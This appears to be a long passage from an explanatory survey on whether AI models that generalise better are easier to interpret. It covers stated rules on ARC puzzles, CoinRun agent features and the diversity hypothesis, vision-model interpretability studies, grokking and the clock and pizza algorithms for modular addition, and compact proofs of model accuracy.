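These results matter less if the models' stated rules were unrelated to their answers, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid was the one the stated rule would give, even when both were wrong. They left out answers with unclear rules or badly formatted grids. With text input, rule and grid matched in 98.1% of o3's cases, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. With images, the rates were between 93% and 98%.

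The team takes this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. A match does rule out one kind of unfaithful explanation, a rule that contradicts the answer beside it, but it doesn't show that the rule caused the answer. A model could reach a grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it. This is a real possibility, since the direct predictors that Li and colleagues trained produced correct grids with no rule. Two different rules can also give the same grid, as with the last-digit program and its false message. The models had already written long chains of thought before giving either the rule or the grid, and it is uncertain whether such written reasoning reflects the underlying computation.

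A stronger test would change something that matters under one rule but not another. If Gemini sorted shapes by colour number, renumbering the colours should change which shapes it removes. Beger and colleagues ran a rough version of this test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the original ARC puzzles and their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves the puzzles themselves unchanged. Accuracy on ARC fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%.

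They conclude that the model has overfitted to the usual numbers and may be using numerical shortcuts. Unfamiliar symbols could also explain some of the drop. The test measured only accuracy, so it does not show how any stated rule relates to the answer given with it.

The rule a model states in one attempt may not describe a settled strategy either. Each model attempted 48 tasks three times. Overall accuracy barely changed between runs, but the rule received the same grade all three times for only 54% to 56% of tasks.

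### How far the comparison with people can go

Much of the human data needed for the comparison is missing. Moskvichev and colleagues asked participants to describe their solution only after they had solved a puzzle, so there are no human rules for wrong grids. Among correct human grids, about 19% came with rules that could not be classified. Leaving those out raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is improbable, but the true difference could be smaller than in the headline figures.

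People also worked from pictures, while the models did best with digits. Someone given rows of digits might take the same shortcuts, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that the usual claims about human-like reasoning rest on the models' scores with digits, so the shortcuts count against those claims whether or not people would take them too.

Grading the rules required judgment, but four graders working independently on 192 rules agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The three models date from 2025, and the team ran none of them at the highest reasoning effort.

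### ARC scores in late 2026

The most capable models now score near the maximum on the original ARC. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, has no demonstrations to explain. Instead, a system has to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments as it goes along, according to the *Leaderboard* published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. OpenAI attributed a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6's score to retaining the model's earlier reasoning and compacting long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, July 2026). In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).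 The same model reached 99.9% with a different harness, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). These may no longer be the highest scores, because OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December (thezvi, *AI #197*).

All these figures measure success at the task, and there appears to be no published grading of the rules that the highest-scoring models state.

### Rules reconstructed from wrong answers

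The closest recent work infers rules from behaviour instead of asking for them. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers to the original ARC puzzles by people and by two openly available reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They started with a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model suggest small edits to it. They ran each edited program and kept only those whose output exactly matched the wrong grid the person or model had given.

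In this way they reproduced 49% of the human errors they considered and 51% to 63% of the models' errors. People, too, adopt rules that miss the concept. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third.

LeGris and colleagues measured task complexity by the number of lines in the correct program. On the training puzzles, the programs that reproduced human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones on average. The editing procedure favours shorter programs, but it shortened them by only 5.2% when applied to correct answers. The simplification grew with task complexity. Their statistical model predicts a reduction of 5.8% for a 7-line program and 15.7% for a 28-line one. GPT-OSS-120B's errors also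 corresponded to simpler rules when it reasoned less. The programs that reproduced its errors were 18.6% shorter than those for correct answers at high reasoning effort and 29.3% shorter at low effort.

Few of the reconstructed rules fitted every demonstration and still gave the wrong test grid. Such rules made up 6.7% of the reproduced errors for Qwen3.5-27B, the more accurate of the two models. In the ConceptARC study, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with a stated rule of this kind. The two studies used different puzzles, models and methods. A search that makes small edits to the correct program is unlikely to find a rule like Gemini's, which sorts shapes by the numbers that encode their colours.

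Because the method starts from wrong answers, it cannot detect when someone reached a correct grid by an unintended rule. It also cannot identify the rule behind many errors, since LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each distinct human error.

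## A game-playing agent whose features became readable as it generalised

The grid-puzzle studies judged models by the rules they stated, or by rules that researchers inferred from their wrong answers. Researchers can also look inside a network to see whether its features become easier to recognise as it gets better at new cases. Chris Olah's curve predicts this over part of its range.

The fullest account of the curve is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), in which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger stresses that he is giving his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they can't express the concepts the task needs and rely on confused approximations. Models become easier to read again as they become able to form crisp concepts. Olah's example is that the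 image classifier InceptionV1 is more interpretable than its weaker predecessor, AlexNet. He expects this improvement to stop at around human level, after which concepts may stay crisp but become alien to people. Hubinger suspects that this final decline reflects the limits of unaided human readers.

In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, an online discussion of the curve, Olah wrote that he drew it for a talk in about 2017 and meant it as a vague intuition. He based it on looking at vision models. A network that classifies handwritten digits directly from the pixels is easy to understand, but adding a single intermediate layer makes it very hard. Larger networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

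He also considers explanations other than confused concepts. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from a harder dataset, so they may have overfitted less, memorising fewer peculiarities of their training examples. They may also have less superposition, in which a network overlaps features to store more of them than it has units, so that one unit responds to several unrelated things. The pattern may also be specific to vision.

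### Finding features in a CoinRun agent

In 2020 a team that included Olah compared interpretability with generalisation in networks with the same architecture. The comparison is close to a fair test of the idea that better generalisation leads to clearer concepts.

The networks played CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The agent is a network that takes one frame at a time as input and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions and an estimate of future reward, called the value function. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function amounts to the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay. The main agent trained for about 2 billion timesteps and fails roughly one level in 200.

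The team looked for features in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. They did this in three steps:

- For each frame, they calculated how much every activation in the layer raised or lowered the value function. The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual levels and adds up the effect of each one along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the whole layer at zero.
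- They used a compression technique to group the layer's channels into a few directions that account for most of these contributions. Each direction is a feature.
- They labelled each feature by looking at the pieces of game images to which it responds most strongly.

The features included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, and they helped to explain the network's errors. In one case, the value function jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

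### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A label such as "buzzsaw" might sound right without describing what the feature does. To test this, the team edited the weights of the next layer to cancel the buzzsaw direction, changing nothing else. In another copy, they cancelled the feature for enemies moving left. Each agent then played 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving-enemy feature removed |
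|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent about 34 times as likely to die on a buzzsaw and no worse at anything else, as expected from the feature's label. The second edit had a slightly less specific effect. It also increased collisions with enemies moving right, which may be because enemies can change direction.

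The explanation was faithful but incomplete. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did with the buzzsaws visible. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways that the labelled feature does not capture.

### From 100 training levels to 100,000

To vary generalisation, the team trained new agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. They measured generalisation as the share of newly generated levels an agent completed. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value function made sense. For example, background scenery should not affect the value function.

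| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (average of two agents) | Features rated interpretable (lowest to highest of four ratings) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 70–96% | 84% |

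Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so training performance did not distinguish them. The agents trained on 100 levels resembled the lookup table for even numbers. Their value functions rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the networks had memorised how many steps remained. The features they used for this were irrelevant background objects.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already found the same gap between training and test performance in other games. Its agents played the levels in a fixed order and became competent at the first several, but when the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

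Interpretability and generalisation both rose across the whole range, but not always together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels improved by 11 percentage points while the average interpretability rating fell from 20% to 14%. That fall depends on one researcher's score of 53% for one of the agents trained on 100 levels. The other three ratings rose from an average of 9% to 15%, which is still very low for agents that could finish three quarters of unseen levels. Most of the increase in ratings came between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. An agent can apparently generalise moderately well even when people can make little sense of its features.

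The four ratings for a given number of levels often differ widely. The team called the process subjective and noisy, and described the results as primarily illustrative. It also acknowledged that the raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value function, and that it stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear, which favours finding a trend.

### The diversity hypothesis

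The team's explanation, called the diversity hypothesis, is that interpretable features usually appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level.

The team's argument that diversity is necessary rests on the assumption that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. If the training data hardly vary, a network can succeed by memorising, without learning general features. The argument that diversity is sufficient is weaker, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. The team therefore claimed only that diversity is very often enough in practice, since a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalisation.

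Differences between the layers fit the hypothesis. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the team found interpretable features mainly in the layer that locates objects. The game has few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised arrangements of colours. Its overall dynamics follow a few simple rules, and the later layers contained combinations of objects that were hard to interpret.

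Other experiments fit this pattern less well. The team retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, and separately added noise to the images. They hoped that a common technique, which synthesises an image to excite a chosen neuron, would then produce something recognisable, but it still produced only clouds of colour. The team suggested that diversity may matter only when the task requires the network to deal with it, since an agent can finish CoinRun levels by spotting small groups of pixels whatever the artwork looks like.

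The experiment also cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of generalisation, because adding levels increased both. Researchers could test generalisation alone by keeping the number of levels at 1,000, improving generalisation in some other way, and checking whether the features became clearer. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

### Larger and more accurate vision models

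If stronger models have crisper concepts, the units of newer image classifiers should be easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine models of 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. For a given unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing scores 50%.

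All nine models scored around 80%, although their accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to about 85%. The newest architectures did slightly worse than the oldest model, GoogLeNet (Olah's InceptionV1). The study therefore provides no evidence that the recovery continued after InceptionV1. It also can't show what happened in the earlier part of the curve, because it did not include AlexNet.

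The scores of 80% also make the models look more interpretable than they are, because the two new images were the most extreme in a large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues retested two models with slightly less extreme images, performance dropped sharply, which means people had understood what excites a unit most but not how it behaves in general.

Two models relevant to the diversity hypothesis had the same architectures as others in the study but were trained on 400 million images with captions instead of about 1 million labelled ones. They were no more interpretable overall, but their later layers were clearly more interpretable than their early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in their counterparts. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts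 if a larger dataset mainly adds variety in objects and scenes, though the training method changed along with the data.

The later paper *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) questions the test in which participants choose between two images. It repeated the task for two of these architectures, replacing the strongly activating examples with moderately activating images that carried almost no information. Participants still scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for the other, because they could work out what the unit did not respond to. Measuring each model's score from its own baseline reverses their ranking.

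Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut. They first used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that separate overlapping features, to reduce the effect of superposition. Participants then saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the six models scored as follows:

| Model | Training | Score for locating features |
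|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |

The bottom four are foundation models, general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks. They classified images more accurately than the supervised models, but people found their features harder to locate than those of ViT-B, which is similar in size. Participants' descriptions of these features also matched the images less well and agreed less with one another. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, which shows that impressions can be misleading.

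Across the six models, the correlation between this score and classification accuracy was −0.48, which was not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that, since only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. The results still count against the expectation that more capable vision models have clearer features. The best predictor of the score was how tightly a feature's activity concentrates in one part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes such local features, scored much higher than DINOv2.

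It is now practical to compare many more models. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with human performance on the two-image task, and *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Brendel Group) applies it to every unit of 835 vision models. Colin and colleagues report that models differ on this score mainly because of a minority of very uninterpretable units, which are linked to superposition.

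### Accuracy and heat maps

Jia, Frank and colleagues found a more favourable result for explanations of single predictions. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, they trained seven image classifiers and used four methods to produce heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction. They counted a heat map as good if it matched the area people had marked as containing the object. One dataset had 200 bird categories, and the other showed landscapes with or without the kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer.

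More accurate classifiers tended to have better heat maps, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.75 for birds and between 0.67 and 0.79 for trees, depending on the method. The result for birds depends on AlexNet, which had the lowest accuracy and some of the worst heat maps. Without it, the published scores give correlations between −0.52 and 0.15. The result for trees still holds without AlexNet, but the test set had only 108 images, and the best classifier got just six more right than the worst.

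Jia and colleagues also followed each network over 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and heat-map quality were positively correlated for every network and method. Comparing a network with itself during training holds the architecture fixed, as the CoinRun experiment did, but any two quantities that improve during training will correlate.

A good heat map shows that a network relies on the right part of the image, but not that people can interpret the features it computes there. These results therefore do not contradict the studies of units, and they fit the CoinRun finding that agents which generalise badly attend to the background.

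### Small and large language models

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, doubts that Olah's curve applies to them. In the exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he says that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, while one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replied that this could still fit the curve if one-layer models belong with linear regression at its readable start and today's largest models are still in the confused middle. That reply makes the curve hard to refute, because any difficulty in interpreting a large model can count as evidence that the model is not yet strong enough.

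Olah answered that superposition probably causes the difficulty in language models, whose features are usually much sparser (active on fewer inputs) than those of vision models. Another commenter suggested measuring the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the fraction. A larger model might score higher on this measure even if people understand a smaller share of it.

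An experiment in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports the emphasis on how networks store features. It compares ordinary language models with one that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. An automated test scored how well descriptions of 100 neurons in each model predicted when those neurons were active, with 0.5 as chance. The sparse model scored 0.866, an ordinary model that predicted held-back text equally well scored 0.605, and an ordinary model of the same width as the sparse one scored 0.667. Networks that generalise equally well to held-back text can therefore differ greatly in how readable their neurons are.

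### A bound on test error

There is also a mathematical argument that explainable models generalise. It concerns local explanations, which use a simple function, such as a linear one, to imitate a complicated model near a particular input. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proved that with high probability:

*test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × misfit on new inputs + 4 × misfit on training inputs + complexity term*

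The errors are average squared differences. The misfit is the average squared difference between the model's output at a point and the output of an explanation built for a nearby point.

If the explanations imitate the model closely, the model's error on new data cannot be much larger than theirs. Because the explanations are simple, their error on new data cannot be much larger than their error on the training data, which is small if the model fits the training data and the explanations fit the model. The factors of 2 and 4 come from applying the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² twice.

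The complexity term measures how much freedom the whole collection of explanations has. It is proportional to ρ × R, apart from a logarithmic factor. R is the capacity of the simple functions to fit random labels, and it typically shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the explanations overlap. It ranges from 1, when they all coincide, to √m, when none overlap (100 for 10,000 examples). When ρ is √m, it cancels the reduction in R, and the bound guarantees nothing useful however much data there is.

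A model therefore gets a good guarantee if simple functions can approximate it over wide, overlapping regions. In experiments on small regression datasets, ρ grew roughly as m to the power 0.2 at a neighbourhood size where the explanations still fitted well, so the bound can be informative in practice.

The guarantee does not work in reverse, since a model can generalise without being easy to imitate locally. For example, the rule for even numbers gives alternating answers, so a straight line can match them only across two neighbouring numbers. The bound is useless for this rule with linear explanations, because they describe the shape of the function around each point, and the rule's regularity lies elsewhere.

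Nagarajan and Li (2021) acknowledge in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, an article for a general audience, that the bound becomes prohibitively large for high-dimensional data. A single CoinRun frame contains 12,288 numbers, so the bound probably offers no useful guarantee for a CoinRun agent.

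## A network that learned modular addition, and how short its explanation can be

In the CoinRun experiment, better generalisation always came with more varied data. The two can be separated in some small networks, which go from memorising to generalising while their architecture and training data stay the same. Such a network soon gets every training example right but does badly on new ones. Thousands of training rounds later, it becomes accurate on new ones too. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network computes.

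The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the training data contained 30% of them, about 3,830. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it starts with no information that 56 comes after 55.

The network is a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 weights, a very small version of the architecture behind language models. An attention layer combines information from the two numbers, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on the 70% of pairs left out of training rose to nearly 100%.

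### Adding numbers as angles

The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times, so the number a has the angle A = 360° × k × a / 113. The computation then has three steps:

1. The network turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, A and B.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
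3. For every possible answer c, with angle C, it computes the score cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 steps always make a whole number of turns, the score is 1 when c is the remainder of a + b, and lower for every other c.

The trained network uses frequency 14, among others, and at this frequency each step is 44.6°. To compute 55 + 71, we can leave out full turns, which puts 55 at 293.1° (cosine 0.392, sine −0.920) and 71 at 286.7° (cosine 0.288, sine −0.958). The identities give a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of −0.640 for the sum, which correspond to 219.8°, the angle of 13.

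A single frequency is not very reliable. Eight steps of 44.6° make 356.8°, almost a full turn, so the wrong answers 5 and 21 score nearly as high as 13. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For simplicity, the table gives all five equal weight.

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 14 | Score at frequency 35 | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
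| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 12 or 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −1.97 |
| 5 or 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 1.40 |

### Removing frequencies from the network

The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, more than 1.4 million in total. A formula with the five frequencies and one fitted weight per frequency accounts for 95% of the variance in these scores. A good fit does not prove that the network works this way, so Nanda and colleagues also altered parts of the network and recorded the effect on the loss. The loss is a measure of error that is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answer.

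- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
- The output depends on the neurons almost entirely through ten combinations of their activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.
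- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

The evidence is stronger than for the CoinRun agent, because the parts outside the explanation contribute nothing useful. The network does better without them.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how far the mechanism had developed at earlier stages of training. They calculated the loss after keeping only these frequencies, and the loss on the training data after removing only these frequencies.

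| Phase | Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The training loss falls, but the network does not yet use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relies more and more on the five frequencies, while its loss on new pairs stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution disappears and the loss on new pairs suddenly drops |

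The mechanism therefore formed well before the network could answer new pairs, though the test results showed no progress for 8,000 passes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which obscures the general one until cleanup.

The change seems to depend on weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks all the weights. Once both solutions fit the training data, weight decay favours the general one because it needs smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. With enough training data, performance on training pairs and new pairs improved together, with no delay.

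*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have used this account of competing solutions to predict further effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise. It also reports grokking outside algorithmic tasks. But measures of hidden progress usually come from analysing the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

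### How long a summary of each solution would be

The general solution has a short summary: the score formula, five frequencies and five weights. A table of all the answers has 12,769 entries. As with the even numbers, a larger task would lengthen the table far more than the summary.

The memorised solution probably has no summary much shorter than a table. The training answers follow the addition rule, but the training pairs were chosen arbitrarily, so a summary would have to list them. It would also have to give the network's answers, mostly wrong, for the roughly 8,900 other pairs. This is a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function, and Nanda and colleagues did not measure it. They expected the memorised solution to be spread over many frequencies, and based one of their two measurements on that assumption.

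*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The experiments support the narrower claim that the network replaced stored answers with a compact procedure. This network can only add modulo 113, so the experiments don't show how a large language model adds.

An even shorter summary is that the network adds modulo 113. This predicts the trained network's answers almost perfectly, but it leaves out the angles and would be equally true of a network that reached the same answers in another way.

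### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms, both of which place the numbers on circles. They call the method described above the clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours, and they call the other the pizza.

A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

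The method fails for numbers opposite each other. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums differ. The scores show this weakness:

- Clock: cos(A + B − C)
- Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is 1 when the two numbers are the same and 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. Unlike in a clock network, how strongly the network favours the right answer therefore depends on how far apart the numbers are.

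Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms. In one network they removed all but one of the circles. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero when the numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

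Which algorithm a network learns depends on details of its architecture. The pizza network had a fixed attention layer that gave both numbers equal weight, while the clock network had an ordinary attention layer. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the design from fixed to ordinary attention, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. For wider networks, the switch happened closer to the ordinary design. Some networks may combine the two algorithms.

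Most of their networks did neither. Among one-layer networks that answered every held-back pair correctly, only about 34% placed the numbers on clear circles by a strict criterion. For networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to later work. So a network can generalise perfectly without using the algorithm found in another network, or any algorithm that researchers have yet described.

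### Turning an explanation into a proof

If each network may need its own explanation, it helps to score explanations by something other than how convincing they sound. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. They then measure the length of the proof and how close b is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as measures of the explanation's simplicity and accuracy, respectively.

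Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of the same design, never gives a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

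At one extreme, the calculation runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes very long and requires no understanding, like the printout of every weight in the loan example. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least zero takes no work and is useless. An explanation helps by letting the proof cover many inputs at once. But wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof must allow for the worst effect the missing part could have on accuracy. A false or vague explanation therefore gives a low b.

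Gross and colleagues tested this on a task they call Max-of-K, in which a network receives K numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers with K = 4 and no neuron layer. On average the networks were right on 99.92% of the nearly 17 million possible inputs.

The explanation is that the attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies them to the output. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. Given 10, 20, 62 and 63, the network puts about 77% of the weight on 63, 23% on 62, and almost none on 10 or 20.

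One proof relies on the attention layer's output being a weighted average. If the network answers correctly when all the distracting numbers are the same, it also answers correctly when they differ. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also rely on attention depending almost entirely on a number's size, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

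| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of the attention layer | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how many quantities someone would still have to look up in the network to describe its behaviour, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that better understanding allows shorter proofs. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and attribute this partly to their limited understanding of how the network copies.

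The proofs save more computation on larger tasks. For K = 20, running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The second proof in the table guaranteed an average of 88.4% in under two minutes.

Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, because they simplified away small parts of what the network does. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the simplification better. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, this fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore only a rough measure of how faithful an explanation is.

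### Small errors without structure

The main obstacle to a short proof is the part of the network that the explanation can't account for. In one Max-of-4 network, the main pattern in the attention layer (larger numbers get more weight) is about 500 times as strong as the next one. The remainder looks like noise and has little effect when the network runs, but its small effect is hard to show in a short proof.

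Unless the proof shows that the errors partly cancel, it has to allow for the largest total they could produce. One hundred errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if they all have the same sign.

In the attention layer, the remainder is a product of four matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying them out shows that the remainder changes the relative attention scores of any two numbers by less than 1.85. A short proof has to avoid that multiplication, and the methods that take less computation gave limits of 5.67, 43, 97 and 2,732. In one case, switching to a limit that takes less computation lowered the guaranteed accuracy for the same network from 63.5% to 29.3%.

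The remainder had a slight pattern. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four matrices with random ones of similar size, the largest difference averaged only 1.31. The real errors also tended to be greater for larger numbers. But this pattern did not give them a tight limit.

They treat difficulties with proofs as difficulties in understanding networks. That is reasonable when the explanation has missed some structure, but they also speculate that in many cases there is no short description of why random errors don't build up. An explanation could then predict a network very well and still give a useless guarantee, and its low score would come from requiring certainty in the worst case. They suggest that future work might accept arguments about typical errors instead.

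### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The Max-of-K networks had no neuron layer, which made them easier to analyse. In the modular-addition networks, earlier researchers knew the neurons' inputs and outputs but had not explained how the neurons turned one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for pizza networks.

They found that the neurons perform numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. At each frequency, the total approximates this integral, in which ReLU replaces negative values with zero and φ runs once around the circle:

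*∫ ReLU[cos((A + B)/2 + φ)] × cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C)*

The right-hand side is the clock score, apart from the constant. The pizza's extra factor multiplies the whole sum, so it does not affect this step.

Yip and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of this approximation without running the network on every pair. The limit was 48% to 70% of the integral's size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Any limit below 100% is informative, but this one is loose, partly because errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel and the researchers knew no efficient way to account for this. The main pattern appeared in most of the 151 networks they trained, although only 100 matched it in every neuron.

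They also found that the clock formula fits the complete network's scores better than the pizza formula, accounting for 98% of the variance against 86%. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which the pizza explanation leaves out. This extra response helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weakest. The earlier finding that the pizza formula fits better came from a network with all but one circle removed, so that test did not measure how well the formula describes the whole network.

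### Attempts with language models

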